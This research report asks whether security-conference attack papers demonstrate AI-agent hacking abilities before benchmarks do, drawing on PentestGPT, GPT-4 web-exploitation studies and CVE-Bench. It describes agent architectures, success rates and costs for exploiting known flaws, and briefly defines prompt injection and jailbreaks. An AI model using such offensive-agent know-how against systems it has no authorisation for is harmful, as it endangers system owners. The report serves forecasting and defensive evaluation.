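# Do security conference papers show what AI agents can do before benchmarks do?

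## Attack papers, agent benchmarks and what it means for one to lead the other

Computer security researchers have long published attacks. They break into a system, report the weakness to its maker and describe the work at a conference so that others can check it and build defences. Since 2023, the attacker in some of these papers has been an AI agent, a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with tools such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the result before choosing the next one. An attack paper, in this report, is a paper whose main result is a demonstrated attack by such an agent.

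Most figures on what agents can do come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring that developers and outside testers use to compare models. Somebody has to build a benchmark before anyone can use it, and it contains only what its builders thought of and found a way to score. A researcher who wants to show that an agent can take over a company network needs no scoring scheme or second model for comparison. Attack papers could therefore plausibly reveal a capability before any benchmark does. Checking whether they have done so requires comparing the dates of the papers and the benchmarks.

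If benchmark scores lag behind what agents can do, forecasts extrapolated from them will lag too. AI laboratories decide which safeguards a model needs before they release it, and they can easily overlook a capability that nobody has measured. Defenders need time to patch software and change their habits. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and recommended continuous monitoring of capabilities and early access for defenders.

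### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

An agent's performance depends on its scaffold and on elicitation, as well as on the model inside it. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and sometimes sub-agents with separate jobs. Elicitation means getting a model to perform to its full ability by improving the scaffold and the prompts, allowing more computation, or letting the model try again.

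*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had to spread through a small Windows network of the kind companies run. One instance of a language model drew up a plan, a second component issued the commands and returned the output, and another instance of the same model judged whether each task had succeeded before the planner moved on. The team tested the agent fully autonomously, with a plan it wrote first, and with a plan written by human experts. The expert plans gave the highest completion rates, though failures remained frequent in all three conditions. A claim that a model can carry out such an attack is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold and the amount of human help.

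One reason to expect attack papers to come before benchmarks is that researchers can spend months working on a single system, while a benchmark has to test many models the same way, which favours a plain scaffold.

### Where attack papers appear

Computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences, where researchers in other fields would use journals. Four conferences dominate academic security research: the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS), the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Authors submit full papers anonymously, and a committee of researchers reviews them.

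Each venue runs two review cycles per meeting. For its August 2027 symposium, USENIX took first-cycle papers until 25 August 2026, scheduled early rejections for 6 October, gave the remaining authors a week in November to answer reviewers, and set decisions for 3 December. The other venues follow a similar schedule up to the decision. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* sets the first day of the conference as the official publication date for accepted papers from both cycles. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires a final copy within a month of acceptance and publishes it immediately. Its May 2026 meeting had deadlines in June and November 2025, according to its notice *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*. Of the four venues, only the NDSS Symposium offers authors a major revision, with a second review a few weeks later.

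| Venue | Paper deadlines | Possible decisions | When accepted papers appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security, 2027 meeting | 25 August 2026; 26 January 2027 | Accept, accept after supervised edits, reject | First cycle: after final papers come in on 14 January 2027. Second cycle: 11 August 2027 |
| ACM CCS, 2026 meeting | 14 January 2026; 29 April 2026 | Accept, minor revision, reject | 15 November 2026 |
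| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026 deadlines and 2027 rules | 5 June 2025; 13 November 2025 | Accept, reject | As soon as the final copy is in, within about a month of acceptance |
| NDSS Symposium, 2027 meeting | 6 May 2026; 19 August 2026 | Accept, minor revision, major revision, reject | In the proceedings of the meeting that opens on 22 March 2027 |

A paper spends about five to ten months in the system even when all goes smoothly, and it often takes longer. All four venues forbid authors to submit the same work to two places at once. USENIX, ACM CCS and NDSS do not let a paper rejected in the first cycle return in the second, and IEEE S&P makes authors wait a year from the original submission before resubmitting. A rejected paper usually starts again somewhere else. USENIX also lets authors request an embargo on an accepted paper until the conference opens.

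USENIX and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) allow authors to post a preprint during review, and NDSS tolerates it without encouraging it. Many attack papers therefore have both a preprint date and a publication date, sometimes far apart, and anyone claiming that a paper "came first" has to specify which date they are using. Disclosing a vulnerability can delay both. IEEE S&P requires authors who find a vulnerability to report it by the deadline for answering reviewers, and a team may well hold back its preprint until the vendor has a fix.

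Practitioner conferences select talks differently. For its December 2026 event in London, Black Hat, a commercial conference series for security professionals, asked for an abstract of 75 to 300 words and a detailed outline, with a white paper optional. The call closed on 22 July, about four and a half months before the talks on 9 and 10 December. In announcing its Las Vegas programme, Black Hat (2026) advertised its review process as a source of "advance intelligence on threats before they become widespread", which amounts to a claim to be a leading indicator. However, speakers need not publish how many attempts the agent made or how many failed, which limits the value of such talks as evidence.

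Machine-learning conferences are a natural place to publish benchmarks. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has a track for evaluations and datasets, and requires working code at submission when the main contribution is a benchmark suite. Its 2026 deadline was 6 May, with decisions on 24 September and the conference in December. Benchmark papers therefore also have publication delays, but benchmark results often avoid them because developers publish new scores in the documents released with a model.

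### Attacks by agents and attacks on agents

Two different kinds of paper use the same terms about AI and attacks. Some are about agents that break into computer systems, and others are about people who compromise agents, for example by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read and follow.

The conferences separate attacks by AI from attacks on AI. In its 2026 instructions, USENIX told authors to file a paper like *PentestGPT*, on language models that help carry out authorised break-ins, under systems security, and a paper on prompt injection under the security of machine learning. ACM CCS applies the same rule, sending work that uses machine learning on a security problem to the track for that problem. A reader who follows only the machine-learning track will find attacks on AI but miss most attacks by AI, which are scattered among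 papers on networks, the web and software.

Only attacks by agents are direct evidence of what agents can do. A successful prompt injection is an attack on an agent. It shows that the agent trusts text it should not, a weakness to which a more capable model may be more or less prone. A hijacked agent that goes on to complete a long and difficult theft does also show capability, because it carried out the difficult part. Such cases are a minority, so counting every paper about AI and attacks would badly overstate the evidence. For example, the 265 papers that the NDSS Symposium accepted for 2026 include a good number on prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).

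### What cyber benchmarks measure and what they leave out

Cyber benchmarks come in three main kinds. The oldest uses capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained hacking puzzles in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden string. These tasks are cheap to run and easy to score, but each is guaranteed to have a solution, usually confined to one machine. Mamun and colleagues criticize Cybench, a widely used set of such tasks, because it has no network of several machines and so cannot test whether an agent can move between machines or revise its picture of the network as it goes.

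In a second kind of benchmark, the agent must reproduce a known flaw. It receives a piece of software with a documented vulnerability, often with a description, and must produce an input that triggers it. The software is real, which is a large improvement over puzzles. But the agent knows that a flaw exists and roughly where, so it is spared the search that takes up much of a human attacker's time. Triggering a flaw also falls short of gaining control of a machine, and details of an old flaw may have been in the model's training data.

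Cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps, come closest to a real operation, but they tend to lack an active defender. Mamun and colleagues note that recent work on ranges does not show how agents would perform against defenders who respond, or in networks with fewer exploitable flaws. Their own test adds endpoint protection and divides each attack into nine or ten separately checked tasks to measure partial progress, but it begins after the attacker already has a foothold in the network.

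Success on one kind of test is weak evidence of success on another. In CAIBench, a collection of several sorts of security test by Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, performance on isolated tasks did not reliably predict end-to-end success. Benchmarks also left parts of a cyberattack largely untested. In 2025, Guo and colleagues judged coverage "very limited" for every stage from delivering an attack to controlling a compromised machine, so almost no benchmark could have shown that agents could carry out one of those stages before a paper did.

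### What economists mean by a leading indicator

Economists have spent decades on a similar problem, finding statistics that turn before the economy does. The best-known American result is the Leading Economic Index, which combines ten data series, including building permits, share prices and new claims for unemployment insurance. According to the Conference Board's *US Leading Economic Index (LEI) Fell Further in January* (2024), the index leads turning points in the business cycle by around seven months.

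A good leading indicator has to do more than move first. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, lists six criteria that researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research used to score candidates. The first two are whether the variable matters in the economy and whether the series measures it well. The third, timing, is how consistently the series has led at past peaks and troughs, and the scorers calculated how likely chance alone was to produce so good a record. The fourth, conformity, is whether the series moved with every expansion and contraction, and the scorers deducted points for "false signals", extra movements that matched neither. The last two are smoothness, or how soon a real turn stands out from noise, and currency, or how promptly the figures come out. In the 1967 version of the scheme, the first four criteria each carried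 a fifth of the weight and the last two a tenth each.

Attack papers lead benchmarks if they show capabilities first, do so in most cases and by margins that don't vary wildly, and are seldom false alarms. A false alarm here is a paper whose result does not hold up outside its own set-up, so it never reappears in a benchmark or in real attacks.

Zarnowitz reports that corporate profits had a strong tendency to lead the business cycle, but that the US Department of Commerce dropped them from its leading index in 1975 because the figures came out only quarterly, after long delays and with repeated revisions. An indicator that changes early can still be published late, and a conference paper whose experiments are a year and a half old has the same problem.

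Even mature indicators give false alarms. The Conference Board's leading index had a long decline, but in February 2024 the Board withdrew its forecast of a recession that year. Its index of current conditions had risen by 1.0 percent in six months.

The analogy is limited because business cycles recur, which gives each series in the index a record across many of them, while an AI capability arrives only once. With a handful of cases, nobody can compute the odds that a run of leads is luck. Famous papers are also a biased sample, because they are famous partly for having been right. An accurate count of false alarms has to include the forgotten papers as well.

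### Measuring the lead

Two quantities express how early a paper was:

*Lead time = date a benchmark first shows the capability − date a paper first shows it*

*Warning time = date of the first documented real use − date a paper first shows it*

Lead time is positive if the paper came first and negative if the benchmark did. A benchmark's date is the day of its first qualifying result, which can be long after its release. When a single paper introduces a benchmark and reports the first qualifying result on it, the lead time is zero.

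Warning time matters more to defenders but is harder to measure. Guo and colleagues sort each stage of an attack by the effect of AI on it: none demonstrated, shown in research papers, shown in real attacks, or deployed on a large scale. Warning time is the interval between the second level and the third. In their 2025 survey, most AI-driven attacks on software had reached only the research level, while phishing and other deception of people was already happening on a large scale. They add that reports of real incidents mostly describe the damage and leave out the procedure, which hides what the AI contributed. Attackers also have no reason to announce themselves. The first documented use may come well after the first actual use, in which case measured warning times will overstate how far ahead the papers were.

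Both formulas presuppose that the paper and the benchmark show the same thing. Two results count as the same capability when they agree on four points:

- **Task.** Finding a flaw, triggering it and using it to take control are separate tasks, even in the same program.
- **Type of target.** A puzzle written for a competition differs from software that people use. A publicly known flaw that some users have yet to patch (a one-day) differs from one that the software's maintainers do not know about (a zero-day).
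- **Degree of autonomy.** An agent that follows an expert's plan, or asks a person what to do when it gets stuck, has not matched one that works alone.
- **Rough success rate.** One success in fifty attempts and one in two are different findings, though 40 and 50 percent are close enough.

The rule leaves room for judgement. If it is too strict, no benchmark ever matches any paper, so every lead never ends. Under too loose a rule, solving a puzzle counts as matching a break-in at a real company.

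In an invented example, a team posts a preprint in March in which an agent, working alone, takes over a simulated office network in about half of its attempts. The paper appears in conference proceedings in August of the next year, and that November a model reaches a similar success rate on a cyber range of similar design. The preprint led the benchmark by 20 months, but the proceedings led it by only 3 because of the 17-month publication lag. If investigators then document a criminal using such an agent the following January, the preprint gave 22 months of warning and the proceedings 5.

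Suppose instead that November passes and no benchmark has shown the capability. The lead is then at least 20 months and keeps growing until a result arrives. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving censored cases out of an average biases it downwards, because the longest leads are the most likely to be still open. Including them at their current value also biases it downwards, but less. How to interpret the lead depends on why the benchmark result is missing. If a suitable range exists and models keep failing on it, either the researchers behind the paper got more out of their model than the testers did, or their result is a false alarm. If nobody has built a suitable range, the lead reflects a gap in testing that one new benchmark could close within weeks.

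## PentestGPT: language models as penetration testers

In a penetration test, security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. They map the target, look for vulnerable services, break in and try to extend their access, ideally to full administrative control, known as root. The work takes scarce expertise and had long been hard to automate. On 13 August 2023, a team led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore posted a preprint on how much of it language models could do. The final version, *PentestGPT* by Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024), appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium on 14 August 2024 and won a Distinguished Artifact Award, a prize for the code and data behind a paper.

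### Lost context and the three modules

The team first tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard with no special software. These chatbots could not run commands themselves, so a certified penetration tester entered whatever the model proposed and reported the output back. All three models could use standard tools, interpret the results and recognise common flaws, but they lost track of long tests. The team counted lost context 74 times across 195 trials, more often than any other cause of failure. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a single scanning tool could produce thousands of tokens (word fragments), so early discoveries were lost before they became useful. The models also focused too much on the latest topic of conversation, testing one service exhaustively while neglecting the others.

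PentestGPT divides the work among three modules, each with its own conversation with the model. The reasoning module, which acts as lead tester, keeps a written tree of everything tried and found, updates it after each result and picks the most promising next task. One command should change only the lowest-level tasks, so the module rejects any update that alters the rest of the tree. The generation module receives the chosen task in a fresh conversation, expands it into steps and writes the exact commands. The parsing module condenses tool output, web pages and source code before passing them to the other two.

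A person still carried out every command. In the first tests, the team told its testers to follow the model's instructions exactly, even when they saw an obvious mistake, and to add no advice. However, the testers used their own knowledge to operate graphical programs, described images in words, and corrected commands written for an outdated version of a tool. PentestGPT also lets its user question the reasoning module and edit the task tree.

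### What the 228.6 percent gain means

The team built its own test from 13 practice machines on HackTheBox and VulnHub, two training platforms for penetration testers. To give credit for partial progress, it divided the known solutions into 182 sub-tasks, such as scanning for open ports or exploiting a particular flaw. Three certified testers then attempted the machines independently to check the list of sub-tasks.

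| System | Easy machines (of 7) | Medium machines (of 4) | Hard machines (of 2) | Sub-tasks (of 182) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 87 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 138 |

Deng and colleagues report in their abstract that PentestGPT increased task completion by 228.6 percent over GPT-3.5. PentestGPT with GPT-4 completed 138 sub-tasks and plain GPT-3.5 completed 42, so the figure combines the effect of the modules with the effect of a better model. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for 45 of the 96 additional sub-tasks, and the modules account for the other 51. The modules' gain is 58.6 percent when both sides use GPT-4, but only 19 percent when both use GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 comparison is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper plain GPT-4 completes 95 sub-tasks, which would reduce the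 gain to 45 percent.

A relative gain is a poor measure of absolute ability because it depends heavily on the starting point. A system that went from 4 sub-tasks to 13 would show about as large a percentage gain and still be nearly useless. Sub-task scores can also mislead, since PentestGPT completed 12 of the 34 sub-tasks on the hard machines without breaking into either one. The most informative result for a forecaster is that it took over 8 of the 13 machines, but none of the hard ones.

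The hard machines often required modifying existing tools or writing new attack code, and the system struggled to do either correctly within a few tries. It also could not interpret images, and it missed subtle clues that a human tester would have followed up.

The models' training data may have included public solutions to the practice machines. The team tried to rule this out by asking the models whether they knew the machines, and wrote that all the machines dated from after 2021. But the paper's worked example uses Carrier, a HackTheBox machine which is dated September 2018 in the paper's reference list.

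A trial on ten machines then active on HackTheBox is therefore better evidence. PentestGPT broke into four easy machines and one of medium difficulty. A machine counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Of the 50 attempts, 17 succeeded, and the trial cost $131.50 in model fees. Under the same rule, the system solved 9 of 21 puzzles from a past capture-the-flag competition, enough for 24th place among 248 teams.

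### The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024

Security benchmarks for agents barely existed when the preprint came out in August 2023. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, date the release of InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag puzzles, to the same month. The set was evidently still growing, since *InterCode* (2023), the paper on the underlying framework, gives the set's size as 100 tasks in one passage and four in another.

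*Language Agents as Hackers*, a workshop paper by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, reported the first scores in October 2023. GPT-4 worked alone in a command line, with at most ten turns per puzzle, and solved 40 of 100 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The researchers had needed an average of 3.5 minutes per puzzle. GPT-4 solved most of the general-skills puzzles but none of the four that involved exploiting a compiled program. When its first approach failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes.

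Researchers released two harder benchmarks in the summer of 2024. In June, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) released *NYU CTF Bench*, a set of 200 puzzles from a university competition, with software that let models attempt them without human help. Shao and colleagues criticised earlier studies for often relying on such help. According to Turtayev and colleagues, models solved fewer than half of the puzzles at release. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the competition's 2022 final but scored zero on the 2023 final, which took place after the period covered by its training data.

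The other benchmark was Cybench, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models announced on 19 August 2024, five days after PentestGPT's publication date (Stanford CRFM, *Cybench*, 2024). It has 40 tasks from professional-level competitions, the hardest of which took the fastest human team nearly 25 hours. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (*Cybench*, 2024) gave each model one attempt per task, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5 percent. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

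Early scores on these benchmarks understated what the models could do. Turtayev and colleagues later tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on InterCode-CTF, and it solved 47 percent of the 85 usable puzzles with one attempt each and 62 percent with ten. Google DeepMind had reported only 29 percent for its Gemini 1.0 model in March 2024. By December, a simple agent built mainly on GPT-4o had reached 95 percent. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data, but the team attributes most of the improvement to better prompts, more tools and repeated attempts. With more effort, testers could therefore have achieved considerably higher scores on InterCode-CTF in 2023.

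### Did PentestGPT lead?

If any score on a hacking puzzle counted as a match for PentestGPT, the leads would be:

| Benchmark | First scores | Lead of the preprint | Lead of the proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | October 2023 | about 2 months | about −10 months |
| NYU CTF Bench | June 2024 | about 10 months | about −2 months |
| Cybench | August 2024 | about 12 months | about 5 days |

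None of these tests closely matches what PentestGPT did. The benchmarks consist of self-contained puzzles, while PentestGPT had to work from the first scan of a machine to full control of it. They also measure models working alone, which PentestGPT did not do. The team's own 13-machine test came out in the same paper, so the paper has no lead over it, and people had to run and score that test.

In February 2026, the same group published a closer comparison, *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026), in which they ran automated agents on the same 13 machines. GPT-5.2 with only a command line and a basic prompt gained root on eight, the same number as PentestGPT with GPT-4 and a human operator. If the operator only did the typing, the PentestGPT preprint came 30 months before this automated result and the proceedings version 18 months before.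 Both figures are upper limits on the lead, since the 2026 paper cites completion rates of 40 to 80 percent on other penetration-testing benchmarks from 2024 and 2025.

The operator may have done more than type commands. The 2026 paper also reports new runs of the original PentestGPT. In the best of three trials, it gained root on five machines with GPT-4o and seven with GPT-5, compared with eight in the earlier test with the older GPT-4. It matched that result only with GPT-5.2 in extended reasoning mode. The second round of experiments alone comprised 10,620 runs across all systems, so human experts can hardly have typed the commands. Default settings may explain part of the shortfall, but the operators' small corrections may well have mattered too.

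Because PentestGPT relied on human help, it does not count as showing autonomous penetration testing before benchmarks did. It did show early that a model could guide a person through a break-in. Later benchmarks never measured that capability because they tested models without a person involved.

### From assistant to autonomous agent

Version 1.0 of the public PentestGPT software came out on 24 December 2025, according to dev.co, a site that profiles open-source projects. Dev.co lists its success rate on benchmark tests as 86.5 percent. According to the PentestGPT project site, the software changed from an interactive assistant to an autonomous agent. By August 2026, it directed Claude Code or Codex, the general-purpose coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, with no human in the loop, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT*. The three modules remain available as a legacy mode for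 people who want to run the test themselves.

The 2026 paper helps explain why the old design lost its importance. Deng and colleagues compared five penetration-testing systems on 104 web-security tasks. The systems completed between 27 and 39 percent of the tasks with GPT-4o and between 40 and 49 percent with GPT-5, so the choice of system mattered less with the newer model. They concluded that many earlier designs, including PentestGPT's method of summarising text, were "workarounds for 2023-era model limitations". Newer models can hold far more text and need less help with tools.

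Planning remained a problem. The team examined 200 failed runs and attributed 58 percent of failures to poor planning or lost information and 42 percent to missing tools or knowledge. Agents could not tell whether a route needed three more steps or thirty, so they persisted with hopeless ones. The new research system, PentestGPT v2, gives each route a difficulty score, which is a weighted average of the estimated number of steps left, the weakness of the evidence, the share of the model's context already in use and the failure rate so far. It abandons a route whose score stays high after several attempts.

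With GPT-5.2, adding better tools to the basic agent raised its total from eight machines to nine. Adding the difficulty-guided search raised it to 11, and adding a separate memory raised it to 12. The machine it failed on used a custom protocol with no public documentation. On a simulated company network of five machines, v2 took over four, while the original PentestGPT took over at most two.

The 13 machines have public solutions, which may inflate these totals. The team therefore entered v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, in a HackTheBox season from May to August 2025, where solutions stayed secret until the season ended. V2 solved 10 of 13 new machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines, whereas the 2023 system, with a human operator, had solved five of ten at those levels. This comparison is the best evidence of progress in the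 series, although the machines were different.

### Did the 2023 work foretell this?

In their first paper, Deng and colleagues wrote that a fully automated system "remains out of reach" and called human involvement vital. They did not predict autonomy or give a rate of improvement from which a reader could have estimated when it would arrive. Autonomy came mostly from better models and general-purpose coding agents, and PentestGPT's three modules turned out to be unnecessary.

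The PentestGPT paper's diagnosis held up better than its design. Forgotten context still accounted for 18 percent of the failures in the 2026 analysis, and storing discoveries outside the conversation still improved results. The 2023 experiments also showed that GPT-4 could already make most of the decisions in a simple break-in. An attentive reader could have concluded that the obvious next step was to connect the model directly to a command line, which Yang and colleagues did for puzzles within two months. The preprint was an early sign of where the field was heading, but it offered little basis for predicting how fast the field would move.

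In February 2026, the researchers still judged fully autonomous penetration testing "distant", because agents at the time could not invent new kinds of attack, recognise deceptive defences or sustain a campaign for weeks.

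## The Illinois papers on exploiting known and unknown flaws

PentestGPT needed a person to carry out its commands. In the first half of 2024, a group led by Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, posted three preprints on GPT-4 agents that attacked software without human help. In the February paper, the agents hacked websites that the group had set up as tests. In the April paper, they exploited published flaws in real software, and in the June paper, teams of agents did so without being given a description of the flaw.

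### Websites built for the test

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) prepared sandboxed websites with 15 flaws, which they rated from easy to hard. They gave the agent a browser, a command line, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web attacks. They used a detailed prompt to encourage it to be creative and to change strategy after a failure, but they didn't tell it which flaw to look for. Each run lasted up to ten minutes. They counted a flaw as exploited if the agent reached a set goal, such as stealing private user data, in at least one of five runs.

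GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3 percent) within five attempts and succeeded in 42.7 percent of individual runs. One attack on a database took 44 actions on average, including dead ends. GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and eight open-source models exploited none. When the team removed both the documents and the detailed prompt, GPT-4's success rate over five attempts fell to 13 percent.

The team also ran the agent on about 50 real websites that looked old and poorly maintained. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal data. The 73 percent success rate came from test sites that all contained a flaw, so it is a poor guide to an agent's chances against an ordinary website.

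### Known flaws, with and without a description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) collects 15 flaws in real software. Fourteen came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the standard public catalogue of known flaws. The last came from an academic paper on a type of database attack that cost a cryptocurrency exchange $50 million. The team used only open-source software and left out any flaw it could not reproduce.

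The agent, written in 91 lines of code, received the CVE description of each flaw and could search the web. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 percent) within five attempts, and 40 percent of its runs succeeded. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those, so it cannot simply have remembered the answers. The other nine models exploited none of the flaws. Neither did two open-source security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, though the team could not run them on several of the targets.

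Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws, or 7 percent. It identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but usually failed to exploit it. The agent tended to try variations on one type of attack without switching to another. Fang and colleagues suggested that a separate planner and sub-agents would help.

### A planner and its specialists

The June preprint described such a system. The final version, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), divides the work among three roles. A planner explores the website and decides which pages and kinds of attack are worth trying. A manager chooses specialists, reads their results, and can send one back with more precise instructions. Of the six specialists, four each handle one class of web flaw, one operates the ZAP scanner, and one is a generalist. They have their own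 instructions and reference documents.

In this design, a specialist can concentrate on one kind of attack because the manager decides when to try something else. In one run against a content-management system, the early specialists explored the administration pages. The manager then sent another specialist to the menus on those pages, where it exploited a second flaw.

The team tested the system on 14 web flaws of medium or higher severity in open-source software. All became public after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version it used, and the team had exploited each one by hand. The team gave the agents no descriptions of the flaws and made sure the agents did not look them up online. However, it tailored the prompts to supply whatever an attack required, such as a user account.

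The team of agents exploited 42 percent of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 18 percent of single runs. The advertised gain of "up to 4.3×" compares its single runs with those of a lone GPT-4 agent that also had no description of the flaws. Over five attempts, which Zhu and colleagues call their primary measure, the gain was 2.0×. A lone agent with the description still did 1.8 times better than the team without it.

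Coordination mattered most. When the researchers called specialists at random instead of through the planner and manager, the success rate over five attempts fell to a sixth of its original level. It fell to half that level when they replaced the specialists with a single generic agent. A stronger model did not help, since OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 reached only 36 percent over five attempts. In 30 percent of its runs, o3 copied commands from the reference documents without adapting them to the website.

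These figures come from the published version. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on a similar system, cites 15 flaws and a 53 percent success rate from the earlier preprint. Dropping one flaw cannot explain the whole difference, because 53 percent of 15 is 8 successes, and removing one flaw would leave at least 7 out of 14, or 50 percent. Some of the other targets or results must have changed. Anyone who recorded the result in June 2024 would have needed to revise it later.

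| Experiment with GPT-4 | Targets | What the agents knew about the flaw | Success within five attempts | Success per run | Model fees per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, February 2024 | 15 flaws on test sites | Nothing | 73% | 43% | $9.81 |
| One-day flaws, April 2024 | 15 published flaws | CVE description, plus web search | 87% | 40% | $8.80 |
| The same, description withheld | The same 15 | Nothing | 7% | Not given | Not given |
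| Agent teams, June 2024 (2026 figures) | 14 published web flaws | Nothing, but user accounts where needed | 42% | 18% | $24.40 |

The group estimated the cost of a success by dividing the average fee for a run by the share of runs that succeeded. In the April paper, $3.52 divided by 0.40 gives $8.80. The researchers put the cost of a human expert at roughly $80, $25 and $75 for the three tasks, based on $50 an hour and guesses about the time needed. They present all the figures as rough estimates. A real attacker would also pay for runs against sites with no flaw to find. At the February paper's average of $4.19 a run, running the agent once on each of the 50 real websites would have cost about $210 to find one minor flaw.

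### Did the agents write the exploits or find them?

The most detailed criticism came from Chris Rohlf, a security specialist who reviewed the first two papers on a personal blog. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) objected that readers knew almost nothing about the test sites and that the team had not compared the agents with existing tools. Programs such as sqlmap had automated some of the same attacks for years. Rohlf considered one flaw in 50 real websites a poor result, especially because the team had picked sites that were likely to be vulnerable.

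The April paper raised a more serious problem. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and the official database entries linked to all of them, so an agent with web search could have copied them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw but no web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. Rohlf concluded that the agent was an "intelligent scanner and crawler", useful for automation but not shown to be able to write exploits.

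The fall from 87 to 7 percent does not show whether the agent copied exploits or wrote its own. Fang and colleagues took it as evidence that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. But an agent without the description also doesn't know what to search for, so it can't look up the public exploits. It would do much worse whether it had been copying exploits or writing them. Supplying the description and blocking the web would separate the two explanations, but the April paper does not include that experiment.

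Kang confirmed part of Rohlf's criticism before Rohlf made it, telling The Register in April 2024 that the agents could follow links in the CVE descriptions. Fang and colleagues note in the paper that many disclosures give no step-by-step instructions, so an attacker has to work out the steps. That is true of disclosures in general but does not answer Rohlf's point about these particular flaws. The June experiment dealt with the problem because the researchers kept the agents from looking up the flaws.

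The group withheld its prompts because OpenAI had asked it to, but offered them to researchers on request. It also argued that security researchers commonly describe an attack without releasing the code. Rohlf replied that the exploits were already public and that secrecy mainly hurt defenders. Rohlf's argument is stronger as far as evidence is concerned, because records of the 13 successful attacks would have shown whether the agent copied its exploits. For most of the flaws, those records would have given attackers little new information.

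The small samples mainly weaken the headline percentages. Even if the 15 flaws had been a random sample, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent. The sample was not random, because the team kept only flaws it could reproduce, which favours simple software. Comparisons on the same flaws are more reliable, because a difference between 13 successes and one is far too large to be luck, whatever caused it.

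*AutoPentest* also questions the June paper's use of the term "zero-day", and rightly, because all 14 flaws already had public CVE entries and only the model lacked information about them. Chu (2026) still uses the label in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which lists "zero-day autonomous exploitation by agent teams" among the developments that older surveys missed.

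Despite these criticisms, the papers support a narrower set of claims. GPT-4 could attack simple websites on its own, and it could turn public information about a flaw into a working attack on real software. A team of agents could sometimes find and exploit a flaw without a description, and did so more often than a lone agent. The papers do not establish that GPT-4 could write exploits for most new flaws or discover flaws that nobody knew about. Fang and colleagues also suggested that their results pointed to an "emergent capability" in GPT-4, though they said this needed more investigation. The evidence for it is weak because public exploits could be found with a search.

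### CVE-Bench

In March 2025, the same group released *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that dealt with several of these weaknesses. They considered every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept 40 critical flaws in free, open-source web applications that they could reproduce. A fixed window leaves less room to pick convenient targets, although the need to reproduce each flaw still favours simpler software. Each flaw took 5 to 24 hours of work to set up and exploit. Software checks whether the agent has achieved any of eight outcomes, such as logging in as an administrator or altering the database.

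The researchers list their own earlier test sets among those too limited to represent real conditions. According to a summary of Kang's 2025 talk on CVE-Bench, earlier benchmarks had suggested that AI could handle 60 percent of real flaws, but their test sets were unrepresentative. The researchers thus largely concede Rohlf's point about sampling.

The scores were much lower than the 42 and 87 percent reported in 2024. With GPT-4o and five attempts, the best agents exploited 13 percent of the flaws without a description and 25 percent with one, according to the results section. But the paper's introduction gives 13 percent for attacks with a description, and *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on security agents, lists the original results as 10 and 12.5 percent. GPT-4o was newer than the model in the 2024 papers, so the likelier causes of the drop are harder targets, stricter scoring and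 a limit of 30 steps per task.

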